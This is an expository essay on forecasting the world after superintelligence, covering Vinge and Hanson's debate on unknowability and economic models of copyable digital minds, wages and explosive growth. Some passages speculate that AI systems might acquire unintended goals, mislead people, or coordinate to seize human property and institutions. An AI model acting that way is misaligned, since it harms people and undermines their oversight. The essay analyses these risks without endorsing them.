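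Bostrom thought people might be able to predict much more from values. He reasoned that humans will create the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence what it values, and it will then be powerful enough to make the world fit those values. Under what he called the "track hypothesis", the most influential people at that time are likely to hold one of only a few sets of values. Each set leads to its own end state, and the world will settle into one of them, so a forecaster could start with a short list of possible futures.

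The weak point in Bostrom's argument is the assumption that the superintelligence will have the values its makers intended. He acknowledged that it might not, but thought this would take a serious mistake. That was easier to believe when people expected programmers to write an AI's goals into its code. Developers now train their systems instead, so a system could end up with goals that nobody chose and that would never have been on Bostrom's list. His argument does show that the future could be predictable if people learned to control what AI systems value before superintelligence arrived.

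### Nielsen on physics and computation

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people can predict something without being certain, as long as they can judge some futures more likely than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Nielsen found it ridiculous to say that nothing can be predicted after superintelligence, because that would mean no evidence or argument should shift the odds.

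His best examples were limits that would apply to any mind, however intelligent. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, a signal that travelled faster than light could also carry a message into the past, and physicists have strong reasons to think this is impossible. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts known since the 1920s, so even well-established theories can imply limits that nobody has noticed yet. Computer science also has limits. For example, the Succinct Circuit Value problem is to work out the output of a huge circuit from a very short description of it. Researchers have proved that the time an ordinary computer needs grows so fast that even modest cases are hopeless in practice.

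Some of these limits restrict what kind of world is possible. At half the speed of light, Bostrom's wave of expansion would reach the nearest star in about eight and a half years and the far side of the galaxy in more than 100,000. A message can go halfway round the Earth in about a fifteenth of a second, but a question sent across the galaxy would not get an answer for well over 100,000 years. In a 1996 essay, Vinge wrote that minds would keep separate identities where the links between them were poor. If he was right, we can predict that superintelligences around different stars would be largely separate minds, even though such beings are supposed to be unknowable.

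Vinge agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could reach. However, replying to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, he warned that some barriers we think are permanent may be misconceptions. This is a reason to be less confident in a limit, but a much weaker one when the limit rests on a mathematical proof than when it rests on a law of physics. A more serious difficulty is that the limits are compatible with very different futures. For example, the speed of light is the same whether people flourish or go extinct. Nielsen admitted that his examples were arguably not the most interesting, and he wasn't sure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions.

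He also questioned whether superintelligence would take over every part of life. Vinge had told Kelly that smarter machines would end the human era, but very intelligent beings may not want to run everything. The physicist Richard Feynman, for instance, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the meaning of "dominant", and they mostly need different things. If superintelligences wanted something that people hardly use, much of human life could continue about as predictably as before.

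Vinge found this plausible and suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. He added that we might still have to share the Earth with "second and third rate superhumans". The comparison with bacteria is only partly reassuring, because bacteria have done very well as a group but antibiotics have killed a great many of them.

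### Insects and goldfish

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the mailing-list discussion, examined the common claim that we could no more understand a posthuman (a being far beyond present humans) than an insect can understand us. Insects probably don't understand anything, so Finney asked instead how well their behaviour suits living among humans. A butterfly flies away from large animals, including people, some of whom are trying to catch it. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have lived on or near humans for thousands of years without knowing anything about human thought, because their instincts deal fairly well with the few things about us that affect them. Finney concluded that we might predict simple things about posthumans in the same way.

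Even the sceptics' own comparison leaves room for useful prediction, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Natural selection shaped those instincts over many generations, as insects that responded badly died, whereas humanity may get only one chance. The instincts also fail when people do something new. Nothing in a mosquito's behaviour prepares it for people draining its marsh, which affects it more than any amount of swatting.

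Hanson rejected the comparison with animals. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand us because it seems incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly, and that may be a difference in kind. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between systems that can express only a few things and general ones that can express almost anything. If a mind has this general ability, a more intelligent mind could explain new ideas to it, even if the explanation had to be long. People also don't have to understand everything individually, since groups already manage systems that are too complicated for any one member.

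Hanson raised another objection in *Incomprehensible Minds*, a post from July 1998. The sciences of mind let us imagine many possible minds, with different strengths and weaknesses, and ask which kinds people would want to build and which would compete well. That work would be futile if the important concepts were beyond us, but he saw no reason to believe they were. He described our view of the future as fading into a fog of possibilities, as it always has, rather than ending at a sharp horizon.

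This is a strong reply to the goldfish comparison, and experience with games supports it. Professional Go players study programs that none of them can beat, and have adopted some ideas from them. But they study the moves after the programs have made them. Sullivan illustrates why timing matters with an early computer chip trying to crack codes that a far more advanced chip generates and changes every day. The old chip might eventually crack each code, but by then the code would be out of date. Similarly, if a superintelligence changed its plans every day and people needed a year to understand each one, they would understand the plans too late to forecast what it would do. Hanson's argument also relies on somebody explaining the new ideas, and a superintelligence might not bother, or might mislead us.

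Hanson therefore shows that superintelligence need not be permanently incomprehensible, but not that we can understand it before it exists, as a forecaster would need to. Fog is a better image than a wall for the limit on what we can foresee, though the fog could be very thick.

### What Vinge conceded

In his replies, Vinge retreated to what he called the mild form of the claim, that progress after superhuman minds arrived would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He thought this was still very credible. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible.

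Vinge suggested that a superhuman mind might be like a human one, in which only a small part of what happens is conscious. The part that made the decisions might be no deeper than a person, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because a vast unconscious system would sort information for it. People could imagine such a being fairly easily, since it would be an exaggerated version of themselves.

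Hanson had also asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for analysing what might come after the singularity. Vinge didn't do so, but he said that he enjoyed such speculation and that it was a matter of life and death if the transition was slow. He attached his 1996 essay as an example. It describes a worldwide network of billions of minds that merge and split as their work requires. He compares them to bacteria, which exchange genes so freely that the losers' solutions survive, and to companies, whose knowledge can outlast them. He called this a "possible flavor of unknowability", although the essay describes it in fair detail.

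At first, Hanson wrote in *Singularity* that Vinge did not seem to mean "unknowable" literally and that it was hard to object much to the milder phrase. But nine days later he gave up on the discussion. As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast change would come, but had left them out of the concept and was unwilling to defend them.

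The complaint is mostly fair. "Less understandable" could describe almost any large change, and nobody explained how to measure it. It does make one comparison that could turn out to be wrong, which is that the effects of superintelligence will be harder to foresee than those of farming or industry were. That is quite likely true, but it is a much weaker claim than that nothing after superintelligence can be foreseen.

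Vinge never settled on the milder version, either. After he retired from teaching, he told Blaschke that the world after superintelligence would be "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". In the 2008 interview with Orban, he again said he believed in the event horizon more strongly than most. Anyone who quotes him on unknowability should therefore say which version they mean, because the arguments support only the milder one.

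### Details, experience and constraints

The event horizon claim is most convincing about details, such as what a superintelligence would invent, in what order, and by what method. The Deep Blue argument applies directly to these. But people have never been good at predicting details. Sullivan points out that nobody in 1798 could foresee how 1898 would turn out, and that Vinge worried instead that we could not even *imagine* the possibilities. The 1998 discussion is some evidence against that, since the participants imagined many possibilities, including Vinge's merging minds, though this doesn't show that any of them was close to the truth.

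The claim is also fairly convincing when applied to what it would be like to *be* a superintelligence. Bostrom imagines a universe whose rulers have arranged it to contain as much pleasure as possible. We might correctly predict this and still have no idea how the pleasure would feel. He accepts that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in this sense as we are to goldfish, but adds that we could still usefully predict much of their behaviour.

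When Vinge used the word "singularity" on a conference panel in 1982, Hans Moravec objected that the change would be intelligible to those who took part in it. "I intend to ride that curve," he said, "and it will be quite clear to me what's going on." Vinge accepted that his own claim might not matter much if people became more intelligent along the way, but he doubted that they would still be the same people. A child includes everything that was in the embryo, he wrote, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had simply moved on to better things. Even if Moravec came to understand the change as it happened, that would not help anyone who has to make a decision today.

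The claim that nothing can be known about a world after superintelligence is least convincing when applied to constraints, the limits and pressures that any mind would face. It gives no reason to think that a superintelligence could send signals faster than light or solve a problem that computer scientists have proved unsolvable. We could infer much less from some constraints than from others. For most people, the most important question is whether humans would be alive and well, and that depends mainly on the superintelligence's goals. Those goals can't be deduced from physics, though developers might be able to predict them, but only if they could reliably give an AI system the goals they intended and check that it had them.

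Competition could be another constraint. Bostrom argued that if many independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. A mind that wasted its resources would tend to lose them to others, whatever it was thinking. This would not apply if there were only one superintelligence, which Bostrom suspected might be the case.

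## What economics says about a world of digital minds

Since the early 1990s, Robin Hanson has analyzed digital minds the way economists predict the effects of a new tax or canal, by changing one assumption and working out how buyers, sellers and investors would respond. He assumes that a mind can run on a computer, so people can copy it like other software, and leaves the rest of economics unchanged. Most of his conclusions about wages, wealth and growth follow from that assumption.

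According to Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson puts the odds that his main book on the subject is completely accurate at less than one in a thousand. But he thinks the broad effects are much easier to foresee. In a comment that Hanson quotes, Vinge wrote that Hanson's focus on economics produced "spectacular insights while avoiding much of the distracting weirdness", though some of it appeared by the end.

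### Copying a contract lawyer

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer. An investor offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start with no job or possessions and might have to repay a loan for its computer. She may well agree if the copy could earn enough to repay the loan and still have a life worth living.

The same reasoning applies to the next copy and the one after that. She keeps agreeing until so many lawyers are competing for work that their pay falls to the lowest level she would accept. Even if most ems refused to copy themselves on these terms, a few willing lawyers could supply the whole market, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers might be copies of one person.

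When lawyers' pay rises today, more students go to law school, but raising and training a new lawyer takes about 25 years. Adding a trained em takes only as long as building another computer. Investors can therefore expand the supply of labour as easily as the supply of machines.

Suppose a human lawyer earns $40 an hour, and the hardware for an equally good digital lawyer rents for $4. Anyone who runs a copy makes a profit of $36 an hour at the going wage. Investors pay for more copies, which undercut one another until the wage is close to $4. If hardware costs halve every two years, the wage falls to about 12 cents after ten years.

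Lawyers might get little warning. While the hardware cost $400 an hour, nobody would use it for legal work. That cost would take between six and seven years to fall to $40, and lawyers' pay could keep rising throughout.

### Why owners gain

Whether humans lose from this depends on what they own besides their ability to work. Suppose that before copying, each hour of work produces goods worth $60, of which the worker gets $40 and the owners of buildings, machines and land get $20. In the standard formula with those shares, output rises with the two-thirds power of the number of workers. If the number of workers grows a thousandfold while the buildings, machines and land stay the same, the hourly wage falls to $4.

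Output then rises a hundredfold, to $6,000. The thousand workers earn $4,000 between them, and nearly all of that pays for the hardware that runs the 999 digital workers. The other $2,000 goes to the owners of property. The income of a person with an average share of the property rises from $60 to $2,004, while the income of a person with no property falls from $40 to $4.

Hanson therefore argued that copying could make almost everyone better off, provided ordinary people owned a broad mix of assets. He advised readers to buy shares and real estate, and suggested that people might trade part of their future wages for other kinds of wealth. He preferred taxing copies to banning them, and giving the money to anyone who would otherwise lose. He also thought a delay would make matters worse, because hardware would be cheaper when copying began, and the first few dozen ems could then fill nearly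 every job before anyone else could compete.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who discussed these results with Hanson, summarised them in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* as a world where humans would continue to consume well above subsistence, while a far larger number of machines earned only enough to keep running. Humans in the example do consume that much on average, but many people own almost nothing except their ability to work. They would need support from a tax, a gift or a new kind of pension.

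### Why the whole economy grows faster

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, turned the argument into a growth model that covers AI as well as ems. Output, Y, is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, K is ordinary capital such as factories, and M is the stock of computers that help workers without replacing them. L is labour, which includes people and any machines intelligent enough to take their place. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input.

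As long as such machines are too expensive, L is just the human workforce, and wages rise with output per person. Once they are cheap enough, investors buy them until a worker's yearly wage equals the yearly cost of a machine:

wage = (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × price of the machine

The owner has to recover the machine's loss of value as well as the interest. If interest is 5 percent and prices halve every two years, the yearly cost is about 40 percent of the price. A machine that runs one mind day and night for $4 an hour therefore costs about $88,000. As long as interest rates stay steady, wages fall as fast as computer prices.

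Hanson then chose values he considered conservative. He set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, and assumed that human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. With these values, world output grows by 4.3 percent a year before machines replace workers and by 45 percent a year afterward, doubling every 18 months.

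Most of that increase comes from falling computer prices. If prices stay constant in Hanson's formula, growth rises only from 2.9 to 4.3 percent when machines replace people. If prices fall by 8 percent a year, growth reaches about 14 percent. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, report that quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013.

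However, what matters is the cost of getting a job done, and better software lowers that too. Thompson and colleagues also report that better algorithms for language models were worth a 22,000-fold increase in computing between 2014 and 2023, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. So growth could still be very fast even if chips improve more slowly.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.24 was enough to make growth accelerate without end. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises such results as "knife-edge", because growth would eventually slow if returns to capital were slightly lower.

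This is a good reason to distrust the infinity, but growth can be very fast without it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, build on Hanson's model and include land, which nobody can produce more of. Returns to capital diminish in this model, but if landowners receive 5 percent of income and machines can do all the work, output still grows 20 times as fast as technology improves. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 20 percent a year, compared with about 1.5 percent when only people can do the work.

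### Three growth modes and perhaps a fourth

Growth of 45 percent a year is far outside anything people have experienced, so Hanson looked at whether growth had ever sped up by a comparable factor. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used estimates of world output over the past two million years. He fitted them with a few periods of steady exponential growth and a gradual or sudden change between one period and the next. In the version he preferred, the doubling times were:

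| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

World output was doubling only about every 15 years when he wrote. He said the difference arose because the change from farming to industry was still under way.

If another jump of similar size followed, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, gives a range of a week to a month. But it also says that output now doubles in about 15 years and that past jumps were 60-fold to 250-fold, which would give three weeks to three months. The range of a week to a month fits the 6.3-year figure better. Hanson later said that the editors had made his opening too bold, and that his own draft said only that such a change "may" come.

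There are so few past transitions that small modelling choices can change the forecast a lot. Hanson's preferred model, which points to a next doubling time of about two weeks, fitted the data with an average error of 1.7 percent. He also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, which had an average error of 1.8 percent and puts the next doubling time anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years. He then tested both models using only data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold.

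The date is even less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson replies that the pattern is one of the few concrete guides available and that it would be foolish to ignore it. That is a fair reason to take a jump seriously, since two earlier jumps of more than a hundredfold show that growth rates can change enormously. But those two jumps are poor evidence of the next one's size or date.

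A new growth mode differs from foom because the whole economy speeds up. Hanson describes a small new sector that grows much faster than the rest of the economy and changes the world's growth rate only once it is large. If a sector starts at a millionth of world output and doubles every month, it equals the rest of the economy after about 20 months. He expects such a sector to buy its inputs from everyone else and to have investors all over the world, in line with his case against a local takeoff. But the same growth figures would also fit a sector owned entirely by one company, and that company would then overtake the rest of the world economy.

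### One accelerating curve

Other economists see a single long acceleration where Hanson sees separate modes. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained it with two assumptions. Everybody can use an idea once someone has had it, so twice as many people, with twice as many inventors among them, improve technology twice as fast. And for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. If N is the size of the population and c is a constant, then

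dN/dt = c × N²

This is the growth equation from earlier with p = 2, and it roughly fits the long-run population record. In the year 1 there were about 170 million people, and the population was growing by 0.06 percent a year. By 1960 there were 3 billion, and growth had risen to 2 percent a year. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that technology had advanced faster where the starting population was larger.

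The pattern ended in the 1960s, when growing wealth stopped leading to faster population growth. Kremer could explain this by assuming that people have fewer children once they are rich enough. The 1960 projection that Thorstad used as a warning was that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but a little over eight billion people were alive that day.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used world output instead of population and allowed for random shocks such as plagues and wars. His curve fits the period from 10,000 BC to 2019 well, and in the median case output becomes infinite in 2047. But for 1820, 1870 and 1913, when he fitted the curve only to earlier data, actual output was higher than in at least 90 percent of his simulations. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks more abrupt than a smooth acceleration would allow, which favours Hanson's account.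 Since 1990, growth has been slower than the curve implies.

Hanson found that a curve of this kind had an average error of 10 percent, a much worse fit than his own sum of four exponentials. However, his curve has more numbers to adjust, and his data go back two million years, to a period for which Roodman considers the figures especially speculative. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leaves open whether the speed-up was continuous or came from a new mode.

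Extending either curve is risky without knowing what drives it, but Kremer's explanation suggests what could restart the acceleration. In the past, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop weakened when extra income stopped producing extra people. If income can buy digital workers who have ideas, the loop resumes without the wait for children to grow up. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* finds that standard growth models typically produce explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively, so the case for it does not depend on extending a historical trend.

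The loop can also use up the resources it depends on. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity depletes to his model, output shot upward and then collapsed. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and that explosive growth is only one possible outcome.

### Do wages have to fall?

Economists who studied full automation in 2025 and 2026 mostly agree with Hanson that labour's share of income would drop towards zero. They disagree about wages, since a worker can receive a smaller share of a much larger total and still be better off.

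This has already happened with ordinary automation. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's falling share of income accounted for 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. But machines in that period mostly took over some tasks and made the tasks left to people more valuable. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises wages when it complements workers and lowers them when it can replace workers completely.

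Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, nevertheless finds that even full automation need not lower wages on average. He assumes that computers can eventually do all valuable work, though some jobs may take so much computing that people keep doing them. A person's wage then can't rise above

output from one unit of computing × units of computing needed to replace the person

If better algorithms halve the computing needed for every task, replacing a worker takes half as much computing. But each unit of computing also produces twice as much, so the computing needed to replace a worker still produces the same amount. A wage that falls from $40 to $4 might buy as much as before, because everything else has become cheaper too.

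Restrepo's proof uses a thought experiment in which a group of workers could always move to a place without AI and produce what they produced before. If a competitive economy keeps them where they are, their work there must be worth at least as much. Some people could still be worse off, but total wages couldn't fall below their level before AI.

The argument fails if the workers need something scarce that the AI economy also uses. They would need land for their AI-free town, and the owners of data centres might outbid them for it. Wages fall in Hanson's model because it has diminishing returns, which a fixed supply of land produces. Restrepo accepts the exception but expects AI to increase the supply of many scarce things, including energy.

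Trammell and Korinek describe another way for wages to fall, even if land is plentiful. When robots become more productive, investors put their money into robots and stop buying the equipment that makes human workers productive. If equipment receives a third of the income in the human part of the economy and robots improve by 10 percent a year, wages rise only if the technology people work with improves by more than 5 percent a year.

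Thompson and colleagues doubt Restrepo's reassurance for a different reason. Restrepo compares full automation with a world without AI, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation, so the last steps of automation could leave them worse off than they are now. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes how that might happen. When machines do some tasks cheaply, the tasks that people still do become more valuable. People then do more of those tasks, which produces the data AI uses to learn them too. If tasks complement one another strongly enough, wages stagnate in the long run.

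People might keep some work because customers want a human to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of professional athletes, since spectators want to watch people race even if robots are faster. In Hanson's growth model, if such work keeps 5 percent of income, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages rise with it. Labour previously earned 25 percent of income in the model, so wages first drop to a fifth of what they would have been, but growth makes up the loss in about five years. The result depends heavily on customers continuing to spend the same share of a rapidly growing income on human company and performance.

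Restrepo also finds that growth doesn't explode, even when AI does all the science. Technology improves faster as computing expands, but output settles into exponential growth. This follows largely from his assumption that computing grows at a fixed rate, whatever happens to the economy. If a richer economy builds more chips, as it presumably would, output and computing can each speed up the other's growth. Thompson and colleagues urge economists to include the production of computing in their models, though they suspect growth in computing will slow.

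### What changes if AI comes before ems

Hanson expected ems to arrive before AI that people had designed from scratch. He guessed that such AI was centuries away, based on what experienced researchers had told him. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he said they typically told him that their fields had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance in twenty years. But large AI models came first, and nobody has produced a working emulation of a human brain.

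Hanson's wage limit applies to any workers that investors can copy and that do the job well enough, whether or not they are ems. The same is true of the shift of income to owners and most of the increase in growth. Investors don't even need an AI model's consent to copy it, and the model need not require a minimum standard of living, so its wage can fall all the way to the cost of computing.

But if only one company had AI that could replace the $40 lawyer, it could charge $39 and keep most of the difference. The price would fall towards $4 only if several companies had AI of similar quality. In 1994 Hanson made a similar point about ems, whose owners might charge extra to recover the cost of training them. The race between AI developers therefore matters for how the gains are shared as well as for foom.

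AI models also have a different mix of abilities from ems. In his 2008 article, Hanson pictured human jobs as land and machines as a rising sea. Ems would be about as good as people at nearly everything, so the land would be a wide plateau, and a small further rise would flood most of it at once. Current AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so the sea rises unevenly, and pay can increase for work that machines have not yet taken over.

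*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates what could happen by 2030 if AI automates office work but not physical work. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and output grows by 15 percent a year. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and nearly one cognitive worker in five is unemployed. Wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34 percent higher than they would have been, though capable robots would remove much of that gain for construction workers. The paper does not assign probabilities to its scenarios.

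Hanson's more colourful forecasts do depend on ems, and they don't follow for an AI whose character comes from training. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a world in which trained ems work in armies of a million copies and the economy may double every few weeks. Ems fall in love, gossip and make art because they are copies of people who did. Hanson expects lenders to favour minds that work hard for little pay, so most workers would be copies of a few unusually willing humans. He thinks they would come to see the end of a short-lived copy as little worse than forgetting a party.

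In a review for Econlib (2016), Caplan granted em technology for the sake of argument but still found that the book's reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". The wage argument is easier to defend than the details of em society, because it depends only on a few willing lawyers and investors who want a profit. Hanson himself wrote in 1994 that the world would be particularly hard to predict once human-level AI arrived or people could greatly modify digital minds.

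### Would superintelligent systems respect property?

In most of these models, humans do well because they own property. Once the wage is 12 cents an hour, people can't live by selling their labour, since an hour's work may not pay for the food needed to do it. They need income from property, and much more capable machines might take that property from them.

Hanson replied that groups able to seize power by force rarely do. Short people don't conspire to murder tall people in their sleep, partly because they have close friends who are tall, and partly because blond people, some of them short, might be the next victims. War is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore recommended letting ems live, work and trade among humans, and thought it might be especially unwise to treat them as property. He added that a similar argument applied to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

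Hanson's own forecast weakens the comparison with short people, who have little in common except their height. He expects a workforce of enormous numbers of copies of a few minds, and copies of one mind could find it much easier to trust one another and act together. He thought some families of copies would be very loyal and others would fight constantly, but a few loyal families might be enough. AI developers also own their models outright today, which is close to the arrangement he advised against.

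Hanson expects fast minds to take over positions of authority and displace slower human committees and regulators. The courts and police that protect human property would then depend on the same minds that might want to take it. Thompson and colleagues warn of a similar danger that is nearer, that the owners of AI companies could gain so much political power that markets no longer pay workers what their work is worth.

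If many AI systems owned property, they would have a reason to want secure ownership, and might protect human property under the same rules. But they could also protect only one another's property. European settlers in North America and Australia had elaborate property law among themselves while they took the land of the people who already lived there.
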